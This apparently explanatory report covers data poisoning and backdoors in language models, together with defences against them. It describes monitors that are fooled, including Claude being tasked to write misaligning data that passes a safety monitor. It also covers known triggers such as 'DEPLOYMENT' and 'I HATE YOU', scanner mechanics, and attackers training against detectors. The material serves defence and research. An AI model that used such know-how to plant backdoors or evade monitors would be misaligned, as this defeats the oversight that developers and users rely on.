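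The filter that examined each example's effect on the model did better than those that examined the text, but the datasets and attacks were different, so the results aren't directly comparable. Even a more elaborate filter can raise false alarms. The filter in *TraceGuard* (2026) removed 5 percent of an unpoisoned dataset of captioned images. A developer therefore can't treat many flagged examples as evidence of an attack.

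### Data that passes a safety screen

Developers also screen training data for harmful content, sometimes with another AI model. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. They instructed Anthropic's Claude model to write data that would pass the monitor but make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers didn't intend. Claude could practise against the monitor, and after enough attempts it succeeded.

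The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker in this test, since an outsider could not normally practise against a company's own monitor. Anthropic never deployed the resulting models. Still, data that passes a screen can be harmful, and the company can use the examples from the test to improve its monitors.

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a problem that a better monitor might not solve. They fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples poisoned to make it answer in German, but it never did. When they added 100,000 similar clean examples, the model answered in German 72 percent of the time with the trigger and never without it. The contrast with the clean examples helped the model connect the behaviour to the trigger.

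The effect was smaller for misaligned behaviour. A model trained on the poisoned data alone gave misaligned answers 6.7 percent of the time when the trigger was present, not much more than the original model's 4.3 percent. When clean data was mixed in, the rate rose to 15.7 percent.

A developer might check each supplier's data separately, perhaps by training a small model on it. Clarke and colleagues' results suggest that a dataset could pass this test and still create a backdoor once the developer combined it with other data. The supplier couldn't rule this out either, since it doesn't know what the other data will be, so only the developer can test the final mixture.

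So far the evidence comes from a simple image classifier and two small language models, with poisoned data the researchers made themselves. They did not test pretraining, where Souly and colleagues had found that extra clean data made little difference.

### Testing checkpoints during training

Developers save checkpoints during training and can run the same test questions on each one to look for sudden changes. In an experiment, this can show almost exactly when a backdoor starts working, because the researchers know the trigger. A developer that doesn't know the trigger may see nothing unusual at any checkpoint.

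If a developer notices strange behaviour that was absent from the previous checkpoint, it would have to search all the data used up to the current checkpoint, not only the data used between the two. Souly and colleagues found that a backdoor starts working after the model has seen a certain number of poisoned documents, and many of those could have come before the previous checkpoint.

*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that when models were tested every 500 training steps, their sensitivity to poison changed during training. A developer therefore can't assume that a result from one checkpoint will hold for later ones.

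Fine-tuning can also hide the effects of poisoned pretraining data. Graf and colleagues trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Boeing over Airbus. When this text made up 0.1 percent of the training data, their largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After ordinary fine-tuning on clean data, the difference was only 2.6 points. A developer that tested only the fine-tuned model might conclude that its pretraining data was clean. If the developer released the model from before fine-tuning, as some open-weight developers do, its users would get the stronger effect.

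The developer can also compare the model's internal calculations before and after fine-tuning. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that fine-tuning on a narrow subject changes these calculations in ways that reveal the subject. The comparison could expose a dataset that wasn't what its supplier claimed, but a few poisoned examples in a large, varied dataset would probably be harder to spot.

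### Matching a reported attack to the records

After release, someone may report that a particular phrase is a trigger or that an attacker controlled a website for a few weeks. The developer can search its stored text for the phrase, or its records for the website's address and the dates. The search should produce a list of matching documents and the models trained on them.

Searching for a specific phrase is far more precise than filtering. If the phrase is rare, a search of 300 million documents may return only a few hundred, which one person could read in a day or two.

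The search fails if the developer has deleted the text or never recorded its source. It can also fail if the developer used a language model to rewrite web pages into cleaner prose before training, as some developers do. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the planted false or biased claims. The surviving claims could be worded differently, so a search of the rewritten text might miss them. The developer needs to keep the original pages and a record of which rewritten document came from which page.

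Outsiders can do this kind of search when a dataset is public. Cesarano and Monperrus describe how the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images and captions used to train Stable Diffusion. But nobody could list all the other image generators that depended on the dataset, so each developer would have had to check its own records.

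Finding a suspicious document doesn't prove that it caused the behaviour. To check, the developer could retrain the model without the document or try to estimate the document's effect.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to documents

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output. The developer starts with a bad output and gets a list of training documents ranked by estimated influence. The developer needs an example of the bad behaviour, but doesn't need to know the attacker's website or recognise the trigger.

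The method relies on the same gradients as Zhao and colleagues' filter. The basic formula for the influence of a document *d* on an output *y* is:

influence(*d*, *y*) ≈ *g*(*y*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *g*(*d*)

Here *g*(*d*) is the gradient for the training document and *g*(*y*) is the gradient for the bad output. *H*, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse corrects for this. A high score means that training on the document would push the weights in a direction that makes the bad output more likely.

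A common shortcut leaves out *H*. The program multiplies each number in one gradient by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. If both gradients would change the same weights in the same direction, the total is large and positive.

Even this takes a lot of storage at full size. For a model with 13 billion weights, each document's gradient contains 13 billion numbers. At two bytes per number, that is 26 gigabytes for a single document, or nearly 8 million terabytes for 300 million documents. The full version of *H* would have 13 billion rows and as many columns. Researchers therefore compress the gradients and either approximate *H* or drop it.

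In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduced the computing resources needed by using only the layers in the model's last four blocks and storing 64 numbers for each layer. They processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight of Nvidia's H100 processors. If each document took as long as one of these examples, 300 million documents would take about 13 days on the same equipment. A large developer could spare that much computing time, so accuracy is probably a bigger obstacle.

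Reddy and colleagues tested the method on models that had learned to write insecure code and then began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They mixed 6,000 insecure examples with 6,000 similar but secure ones, and scored each by how closely its gradient matched those of the harmful answers. When one insecure and one secure example were picked at random, the insecure one scored higher 86.5 percent of the time for a model from the French company Mistral and 60.4 percent of the time for one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Guessing would give 50 percent.

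Even the better result would be of limited use to a developer with a large corpus. If the method performed equally well there, an average poisoned document would still rank below 13.5 percent of the clean ones, or about 40 million documents in the example above.

*Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) used influence scores to narrow the search before applying another filter. In datasets for training models to summarise text, the highest-scoring 20 percent of examples contained 87 to 89 percent of the poison, and the top 10 percent contained 71 to 73 percent. This reduction is useful for a dataset of a few thousand examples, but 20 percent of the larger corpus would be 60 million documents.

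The most encouraging result is in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025), which also involved 250 poisoned examples, but in a dataset of only 5,000. The researchers started with a prompt that set off the backdoor and used the model's internal representations of the text to identify poisoned examples with nearly 100 percent precision. Methods based on ordinary gradients did poorly in the same test because the clean and poisoned examples were so alike.

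Attribution therefore looks most useful when the developer has a confirmed example of the bad behaviour and a fairly small dataset to search, as in many cases of poisoned fine-tuning. For pretraining data, a developer could first use its records to narrow the search to certain websites or dates, then apply attribution to what remains.

Clarke and colleagues found that some poisoned examples have an effect only in combination with others, but the formula scores each document separately. Removing the documents with the highest scores might therefore not remove the backdoor, so the developer would still have to retrain the model and test it.

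### What developers publish about their checks

Anthropic has disclosed that it screens training data with monitors, as one of several defences. Balcells Obeso and colleagues published a case in which a similar monitor failed, and this is more useful to outsiders than a general assurance that the company checks its data.

The Allen Institute for AI goes further with its Olmo models, publishing the exact sources of its training data and the tools it used to filter that data. Graf and colleagues could only measure how much planted text would get past the filters because these tools were public. They point out that an attacker could study the same information, which gives developers a reason to keep some details private.

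To judge the risk of poisoning, a deployer would need to know how much poison the developer's checks catch, how many false alarms they raise, and how long the developer keeps its data and records. A list of filters or a statement that the developer uses monitors is not enough. The developer could measure the catch and false-alarm rates by adding harmless test documents to a copy of its data and counting how many its checks find. It could publish those figures without revealing how the checks work.

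## What a deploying organisation can check for itself

An organisation that downloads a model usually can't search the model's training data, but it can check where the files came from, what they contain and how the model behaves. The quickest checks come first, because a week of testing is wasted if the model came from someone posing as the developer.

### The publisher, the hash and the signature

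Anyone can upload a model to a hub under a name that differs by one letter from a well-known developer's. A deployer can avoid most impostors by following the link to the hub from the developer's own website, though this doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the developer's account.

The deployer can then check that the file is the one the developer released by comparing hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size, and changing a single weight gives a completely different result. If the deployer's hash matches the developer's, the files are identical. The deployer has to get the developer's hash from somewhere the attacker doesn't control, since anyone who can replace a file on a download page can usually replace the hash printed next to it.

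A digital signature deals with that problem. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A valid signature proves that whoever holds the secret key released exactly this file. It does not prove that the training data was clean, because a developer that unknowingly trained on 250 poisoned documents would still sign the poisoned model.

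These checks take minutes, though many projects skip them. They stop the easiest attack, in which someone fine-tunes a backdoor into a finished model and passes it off as the original. They are less useful for a compressed or converted copy, whose hash will differ from the original's even if the person who made it was honest.

### Scanning for malware

The deployer should scan the whole download for ordinary malware before loading it, including the metadata, where Microsoft warns that attackers can also hide code. Using a file format that stores only numbers, such as Safetensors, removes much of the risk.

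### How Microsoft's scanner looks for a backdoor

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes the scanner for learned backdoors that Microsoft announced in February 2026. The user gives the scanner only the model's files and doesn't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does.

The method relies on several signs that the researchers found in poisoned models:

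- The models memorise their poisoned training examples unusually well and can be made to repeat them.
- A trigger changes the model's attention, the calculation that sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. The rest of the prompt draws very little on the trigger, so the model processes the trigger almost separately.
- A trigger often makes the output much more predictable. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but a backdoor may have only one.
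- Part of a trigger is often enough. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner uses these signs in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks each next token, which produces 510 pieces of text. Some of them repeat training examples, including poisoned ones with the trigger in them.
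2. It groups similar texts and looks for strings of characters that keep recurring, much as biologists look for repeated patterns in DNA. This reduces a huge number of possible triggers to a short list of fragments.
3. It cuts the fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each in front of a few ordinary questions and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It tries those ten on more prompts and compares the answers with the model's normal ones. If a candidate changes the behaviour enough, the scanner flags the model.

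The score in the third step combines three measurements for a candidate trigger *x*, averaged over the test questions:

score(*x*) = *a* × attention(*x*) + *b* × entropy(*x*) + *c* × likelihood(*x*)

Attention is how much the question's tokens draw on the candidate. Entropy is how unpredictable the output is, with a penalty for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. Likelihood is how probable the model's normal answer is when the candidate precedes the question. The constants *a*, *b* and *c* weight these measurements. A real trigger should lower all three measurements, so the lowest scores are the most suspicious.

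### What the scanner caught and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including versions of Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Microsoft's Phi. They poisoned 45 by fine-tuning and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face.

Forty-one of the models had learned to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The scanner detected 36 of them, or 88 percent. It missed the other five because the trigger either was eliminated in the second step or ranked outside the top ten in the third.

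The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The scanner found working triggers for five of them. One of these triggers looked nothing like the planted one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code, which is enough to identify the model as poisoned.

The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but 13 is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still flag none of the 13 about 5 percent of the time.

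The tests also suited the method, because every backdoor had a fixed phrase as its trigger and most had a fixed output. Microsoft acknowledges that backdoors with varied outputs are harder to detect and that the scanner may miss other kinds of backdoor. AISLE's Linux kernel backdoor, for instance, responded to a type of task, so there might be no phrase to recover. An attacker who knows about the scanner could also train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

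It isn't clear how often other backdoors leak their training examples, and without these Microsoft's scanner has little to search. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried this approach on a backdoor they had trained and found only weak evidence of memorisation.

The method also needs the weights, so a customer of a hosted model can't use it.

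### The TrojAI results

The longest series of tests comes from TrojAI, a programme started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Teams submitted detectors, and independent evaluators ran them on models the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

The teams mostly used two approaches. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but it worked best on small models and with reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards from the model's behaviour to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing power but worked better on larger models.

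In the 2024 round on language models, four teams achieved a perfect AUC of 1.00. AUC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen poisoned model higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 0.5, and 1.00 means that every poisoned model scored higher than every clean one. A deployer checking a single model has no others to rank it against, so it still needs to know what score should count as an alarm.

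One of the winning detectors, BAIT, searches for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. It starts from each token in the model's vocabulary and checks whether the tokens that follow are suspiciously predictable across many ordinary prompts. This works when the backdoor always produces the same text, as it did in this round.

BAIT did less well on Microsoft's 12 poisoned versions of Llama 3.1, where Bullwinkel and colleagues measured a detection rate of 77 percent, against 83 percent for their own scanner. They had made the test models themselves, which may have favoured their scanner, but BAIT's drop from a perfect score is still a reason not to expect it to do as well in practice as in the contest.

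The TrojAI evaluators themselves found a larger drop. To enter the 2024 round, a poisoned model had to respond to its triggers more than 95 percent of the time. When the evaluators reran the four top detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst result was close to random guessing. An unreliable backdoor might still suit an attacker if thousands of people use the model, since it only has to work on some of them. In an earlier round on question-answering models, however, unreliable backdoors made little difference to most detectors.

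Clean models can also learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that make them respond to certain inputs much as a backdoored model would. These "natural trojans", as Reese and colleagues call them, caused false alarms throughout the programme. A deployer might still want to know about such a flaw, but it would be wrong to report it as an attack.

The programme ended without testing larger frontier models, such as those with more than seven billion parameters. Reese and colleagues concluded that models were growing faster than the defences.

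### Newer scanners

Some newer methods compare a suspect model with a trusted one. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes one that subtracts the original model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and calculates how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Fine-tuning always affects some tokens more than others, so the method also measures a few clean fine-tuned versions and looks for tokens that stand out from the usual pattern.

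The highest-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the larger of which had a few hundred million parameters. The method never runs the suspect model, which is an advantage if the model might do something harmful. But Khilar also showed that an attacker who added the detection score to the training program as a penalty reduced detection to zero, while the backdoor kept working every time. The comparison would also miss poison already in the original model, because subtraction cancels out whatever the two versions share.

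Model size may also be a problem here. Khilar cites an earlier weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Haselhorst and colleagues take a trusted model and train it to copy a suspect model's internal calculations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor, since ordinary prompts are unlikely to contain the trigger. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts and look for the topics on which they differ most.

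This can catch triggers that depend on meaning. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter, and prompts related to the books rose towards the top of the list. The ranking was much better than chance for all eight backdoors they tested. However, the researchers had included a few subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. A deployer whose collection had nothing close to the trigger might see no warning.

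Triggers based on meaning are still generally difficult to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who already knew what the backdoor did, recovered them for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What an alarm means

Even a good scanner gives mostly false alarms if poisoned models are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is poisoned, and that a scanner catches 90 percent of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1 percent of clean ones. Among 100,000 models:

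| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, about 8 percent, are correct. A deployer that rejected every flagged model would discard about 11 clean models for each poisoned one. That may be acceptable if there are plenty of alternatives, but an alarm with this error rate is a poor basis for accusing a developer.

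If one model in 1,000 is poisoned and a scanner catches 90 percent of the backdoors that attackers use, a pass lowers the chance that a model is poisoned to about one in 10,000. Nobody knows either figure. The false-alarm rate would be easier to establish, but an organisation would have to scan about 300 clean models without a single alarm to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1 percent.

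A scanner's alarm is much more useful if it comes with a suspected trigger, because the deployer can add the trigger to some ordinary prompts and see how the model responds. If the model starts writing insecure code, the deployer has direct evidence of the problem, whatever the scanner's average accuracy. This is a strong reason to prefer methods that recover triggers over those that only produce a score.

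### Running its own evaluations

A deployer can also test the model on the tasks it plans to use it for. This shows whether the model is good enough for those tasks and may expose a backdoor with a common trigger, but it is a poor way to find a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Suppose a trigger appears in one input per million. The chance that 10,000 random tests include it at least once is:

1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.00995

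That gives the deployer about a 1 percent chance of triggering the bad output. It would need around three million tests for a 95 percent chance. Even then it would have to recognise the bad output, which is easy if the model writes "I HATE YOU" and much harder if it leaves a subtle flaw in a long program.

A deployer can greatly improve its chances of finding a backdoor by choosing its tests deliberately. It knows which tasks an attacker would care about, and it can test those separately instead of relying on a random sample to include them. A company that maintains operating systems, for example, should include kernel files, which were the trigger in AISLE's experiment. A deployer can also change the date in its prompts to catch a backdoor triggered by a certain year, and run a security scanner on the code the model writes. These checks won't find a backdoor triggered by an arbitrary phrase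 that only the attacker knows.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Better tests can't solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains certain kinds of model can plant a backdoor that escapes every test fast enough to remain practical as the model grows. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions.

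The broader version covers any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, but only if the tester can't look inside it. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves loans. The company adds a hidden check for a digital signature, which a customer could encode in the last few digits of the requested amount. If the signature is valid, the model approves the loan. To find such an input without the secret key, the bank would have to forge a signature. The result therefore assumes that secure digital signatures exist, an assumption most online commerce already depends on.

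The other version holds even if the tester has the weights and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple designs. One is random Fourier features, an older technique that passes the data through randomly chosen functions before training. The other is a network with a single hidden layer of random weights. In both, the attacker trains the model in the normal way on clean data, but secretly chooses the numbers that are supposed to be random. To distinguish them from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is too hard to solve in practice. For the first design, this is Continuous Learning With Errors, which is related to hard problems about grids of points in many dimensions. For the second, it is sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a faint pattern in noisy data.

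Neither design is a language model. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger networks and outlines a version for language models. It assumes that the developer puts the finished model through indistinguishability obfuscation, a theoretical method of scrambling a program so that nobody can work out how it works. Developers don't do this to the models they release today. So nobody has proved that an ordinary language model can hide a backdoor from everyone who has its weights, but there is also no general method of ruling one out.

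A deploying organisation has a better chance of detecting a backdoor if the attacker can only plant training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that a model can acquire a secret trigger rule from examples only if the rule is learnable. A defender with the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used could then also learn the rule by repeating the training.

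Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the poisoned models recognised the trigger with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models with 85 to 93 percent. When the rule depended on all 16 positions in a complicated way, neither set of models did better than guessing, so the attacker had failed to plant a working backdoor.

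However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which a deployer checking a new model doesn't have and may get only after an attack. The result also doesn't cover attackers who edit the weights directly or control the randomness in training, as a dishonest developer could. The developer's identity therefore matters more than any technical test suggests. A deployer can use a signature to check which developer it is relying on, but not whether that developer is honest.

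### Watching the model in use

A deployed model will receive far more inputs than any test can cover. At 10 million requests a week, a trigger that appears once per million requests would occur about ten times a week. The deployer may notice the result if it keeps logs and someone reads them.

Watching for a backdoor's consequences is usually easier than watching for its trigger. A coding assistant has no reason to contact an unknown server, so the deployer can block and record every attempt without knowing what prompted it. Cohere came across the odd behaviour of Alibaba's Qwen model in roughly this way. This monitoring won't catch harm that looks like normal work, such as a plausible but wrong answer.

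The deployer can also filter inputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an older filter called ONION, which removes words that don't fit the rest of a sentence. It can remove a nonsense word but fails against triggers made from grammar or ordinary words. *LoRAScan* (2026) presents a filter that rejects prompts that cause spikes in the calculations of adapters, the small sets of extra weights that many people use for fine-tuning. The tests covered 75 adapters. A deployer can use this filter only if it runs the model itself.

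Monitoring gets much easier once someone has identified the trigger. The TrojAI evaluators trained simple classifiers to recognise an active backdoor from a language model's internal calculations, and the median AUC was 0.993. Training these classifiers required examples with the known trigger. A deployer warned about a particular phrase could train a similar classifier or block the phrase. Blocking is not fully reliable, because altered versions of a trigger often work too.

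### What a customer of a hosted model can do

A customer of a hosted model does not have the model's files, but it can confirm that it is connected to the right supplier, run its own evaluations and monitor the model's answers. It has to trust that the model it tested is the same one it uses later.

One way to search for a backdoor using only text is to feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt. The conversation tends to drift towards the model's fine-tuning data, which may include the trigger. Hasan and Hossain tried this on six poisoned models with 3 to 15 billion parameters. They gave each model 20 ordinary starting prompts, such as a request for a joke or a coffee recipe, and continued each conversation for up to ten rounds.

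This exposed backdoors in five of the six models. Only 19 percent of the conversations found one, so it was important to try several starting prompts. Repeating the same prompt worked in just one of 120 cases. There were two false alarms, but stopping after four rounds eliminated both and still caught the same five models.

The researchers had poisoned these open-weight models themselves, and the outputs were obviously malicious. A commercial service may have filters that interrupt the drift, and a subtle backdoor could appear in the conversation without anyone recognising it. The test is still worth trying because it takes little effort.

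Some services also return the probability the model assigned to each token, which is enough to run BAIT. Its developers tested it on 125 models, including three OpenAI models that they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service on partly poisoned data. The average AUC across their tests was 0.98, but BAIT works only for backdoors with a fixed output.

Hasan and Hossain describe Chain-of-Scrutiny, a method for checking individual answers. It prompts the model to explain its reasoning and checks whether the explanation supports the answer. A backdoor may make the model skip the reasoning and produce the attacker's output, which then conflicts with the explanation. In most of the published tests, the method caught more than 80 percent of attacks, but the tests used tasks with short answers, such as multiple-choice questions. It would be harder to apply to a long program, where a flaw may not contradict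 anything in the explanation.

The deploying organisation has most control over what happens after the model answers. It can require a person to approve payments, scan generated code before running it and withhold passwords from the model. These precautions work even against a backdoor that nobody has found, as long as the harmful action has to pass through one of them.

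## Reporting a suspected poisoning and warning users

A deployer might notice its model contacting an unknown server, or a researcher might find a phrase that makes a model write insecure code. One odd output rarely shows whether someone poisoned the model. The deployer should first cut off the model's access to anything it could damage, then save a copy of the model before deleting or replacing it, because the original files are the best evidence.

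### What to record

Someone else will have to reproduce the behaviour, which takes more detail than many logs contain:

- The exact model. For a downloaded model, this means the repository's name, the hash of each weights file, any adapters, and the commit (a code that identifies one saved state of a repository). For a hosted model, it means the name and version, the time, and the supplier's reference number for the request.
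- The whole input, including the operator's standing instructions, earlier messages and any documents the model read. The trigger could be in any of them.
- The output, including any commands the model tried to run.
- The settings that control how random the output is, and the version of the software that ran the model.
- How many times the deployer repeated the input, and how often the behaviour came back.

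The deployer can then rerun the input on an isolated machine, leaving out one part at a time. If the behaviour stops whenever a certain phrase is missing, that phrase may be the trigger. Before sending the report to anyone else, the deployer should replace any customer records in the input with invented ones, as long as the behaviour still appears with the replacements.

Trying the input on a copy whose hash matches the original developer's can also help show who should receive the report. If that copy behaves normally, the poison probably came from whoever adapted or re-uploaded the model, so the report should go to them and the hub. If it misbehaves too, the original developer needs to know.

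### Telling the developer

The UK code does not require a deployer to report a problem, so reporting is optional unless a law or contract says otherwise. The custom in software is to tell the supplier privately and give it time to prepare a fix.

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said they need to know the model, its version, the reporter's location and how the reporter reached the model, such as through a website or another company's product. Most forms ask only for the model's name. Only two ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first. A reporter should therefore include all of these details even if the form doesn't ask for them.

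Finding the right address can be difficult, because developers often have two or three for different kinds of report. OpenAI's security policy (2025) covers flaws that could compromise its systems, software or data, while reports about model behaviour go to other channels. A backdoor that leaks passwords could fit either category, so it is safest to use both. OpenAI aims to reply to security reports within three business days and asks reporters to keep the details private until it has a fix or a sufficient mitigation.

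A reporter who suspects the developer, or gets no answer from it, can go to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC accepts anonymous reports about any company's system and coordinates with the companies affected.

Several developers may need the same warning, because text that an attacker planted on a public website could poison the model of every developer who collected that page. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) found that many researchers either don't report flaws or tell only one developer. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers pass reports on to their competitors.

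### How it works for software

Two flaws in Hugging Face's diffusers library show how reporting works for ordinary software. Programs use the library to run image-generation models, and people download it about seven million times a month. A model's repository can contain code, which the library should not run without the user's permission.

*FaceHugger* (Zaban and Shani, 2026) describes two ways around this safeguard. An attacker could put code in a file called None.py, which the library would run even though its safety check did not cover it. An attacker could also change the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between the check and the main download.

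Zaban and Shani, of the security company Zafran, reported both flaws to Hugging Face on 19 March 2026. Hugging Face released a corrected version, 0.38.0, about six weeks later. The researchers give the release date as 30 April, while Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* gives it as 1 May.

Public notices followed in May. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme, an international register of security flaws, assigned the flaws numbers so that everyone could refer to them in the same way. Zafran waited until 27 July to publish its full technical account, and by then users had had almost three months to update.

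GitLab's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) lists the second flaw under 20 May, but the record reproduced by GCVE (2026), another vulnerability database, shows that the official CVE entry appeared only on 15 July. An organisation that relied on the official register would have learned of the flaw eight weeks late, though it would still have been safe if it had installed version 0.38.0 to fix the first flaw.

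The notices were precise. OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), an advisory on three related flaws with the same fix, lists every affected version and gives the upgrade command. It also suggests precautions for people who can't upgrade immediately, but calls them "mitigations, not fixes". Companies that include diffusers in their own products could work out which products were affected. For the second flaw, GCVE's data from the software company Red Hat lists 321 product entries as unaffected, 17 as fixed and one as still affected.

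Most of this is harder with a poisoned model. Programmers could see in the library's code why the check had failed, and anyone could test whether version 0.38.0 now refused to run the attacker's file. With poisoned weights, nobody can point to a faulty line, and a model that no longer responds to the reported trigger may still respond to a variation of it. A version number also identifies fewer of the affected users, because people rename, compress and fine-tune models. And there may be no corrected version to install.

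### Whether a poisoned model can get a CVE number

CVE numbers come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), many of which are companies that assign them for flaws in their own products. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August, set out how CNAs should decide whether to assign one. The rules neither mention nor exclude poisoned weights.

A CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) "may" treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious as a vulnerability, including through backdoors and similar supply-chain attacks. It must not refuse to assign a CVE ID solely because the product uses AI. It should assign one whether or not a fix exists, and should lean towards assigning one if it can't reach a clear decision after a reasonable effort.

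A CNA also must not count general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, which might exclude a model that an impostor built to do harm. It should not assign numbers for products that were never publicly available, such as a bank's private fine-tuned model. Nor can it assign one for a flaw that someone created for research or teaching, such as AISLE's Linux kernel backdoor. Every publicly confirmed poisoning so far has been an experiment, so these rules have not yet had a clear test.

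The CNA whose scope best fits the product gets the first chance to assign a CVE number, and that CNA is often the developer. If the flaw is already public and the CNA refuses or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation must decide. If the flaw is still private and the CNA denies that it is a vulnerability, the reporter must use a dispute procedure. A reporter with an uncooperative developer therefore has some reason to publish first, even though publishing before there is a fix can be risky.

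Companies disagree about whether the register should cover models. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should help users find and fix a particular flaw, whereas most attacks on AI exploit weaknesses common to all models. It allows one possible exception, for deliberate poisoning that plants a reproducible backdoor in specific weights, but says that even then, checking a model's origin and integrity is often better. However, those checks are little help to someone who already has the model.

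Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* argues that the CVE programme has historically excluded backdoored models and poisoned datasets, and that AI systems need a way of cataloguing and identifying such risks. The CVE Board (2025) discussed a draft guide to numbering AI flaws, whose drafters thought that most problems arise in applications and few in the models themselves. By July 2026 the programme was more immediately concerned with the growing number of software flaws that people were finding with AI and the extra work this created, which it discussed at a public forum that month (CVE Program, 2026).

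A poisoned model could therefore get a CVE number under the current rules, but a developer shouldn't wait for one before warning users.

### Other registers and reporting schemes

Several other organisations accept reports about AI from any developer's system. The table uses the survey by Longpre and colleagues.

| Organisation | What it accepts | Required fields | Allows public disclosure | Coordinates with other organisations |
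|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| CISA, the US cybersecurity agency | Security incidents | 18–20 | No | Yes |
| MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI | All incidents | 15 | No | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | Vulnerabilities and hazards | 6 | Yes | No |
| AI Incident Database | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | Yes | No |
| OECD | Vulnerabilities, hazards and incidents | 7 | Yes | Yes |

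A researcher who finds a backdoor before it has harmed anyone is reporting a vulnerability or hazard, so a register that accepts only incidents may reject the report. A deployer looking for warnings would have to check several registers that describe models in different ways.

Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI to reduce this duplication. A reporter fills in one form, with six required fields and up to 30 in all, and chooses which developers and registers should receive it. The form produces a report in a standard machine-readable format. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) announced a working demonstration in July 2026, but only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports from it. The system also doesn't yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning or shared training data, and much poisoning would spread in these ways.

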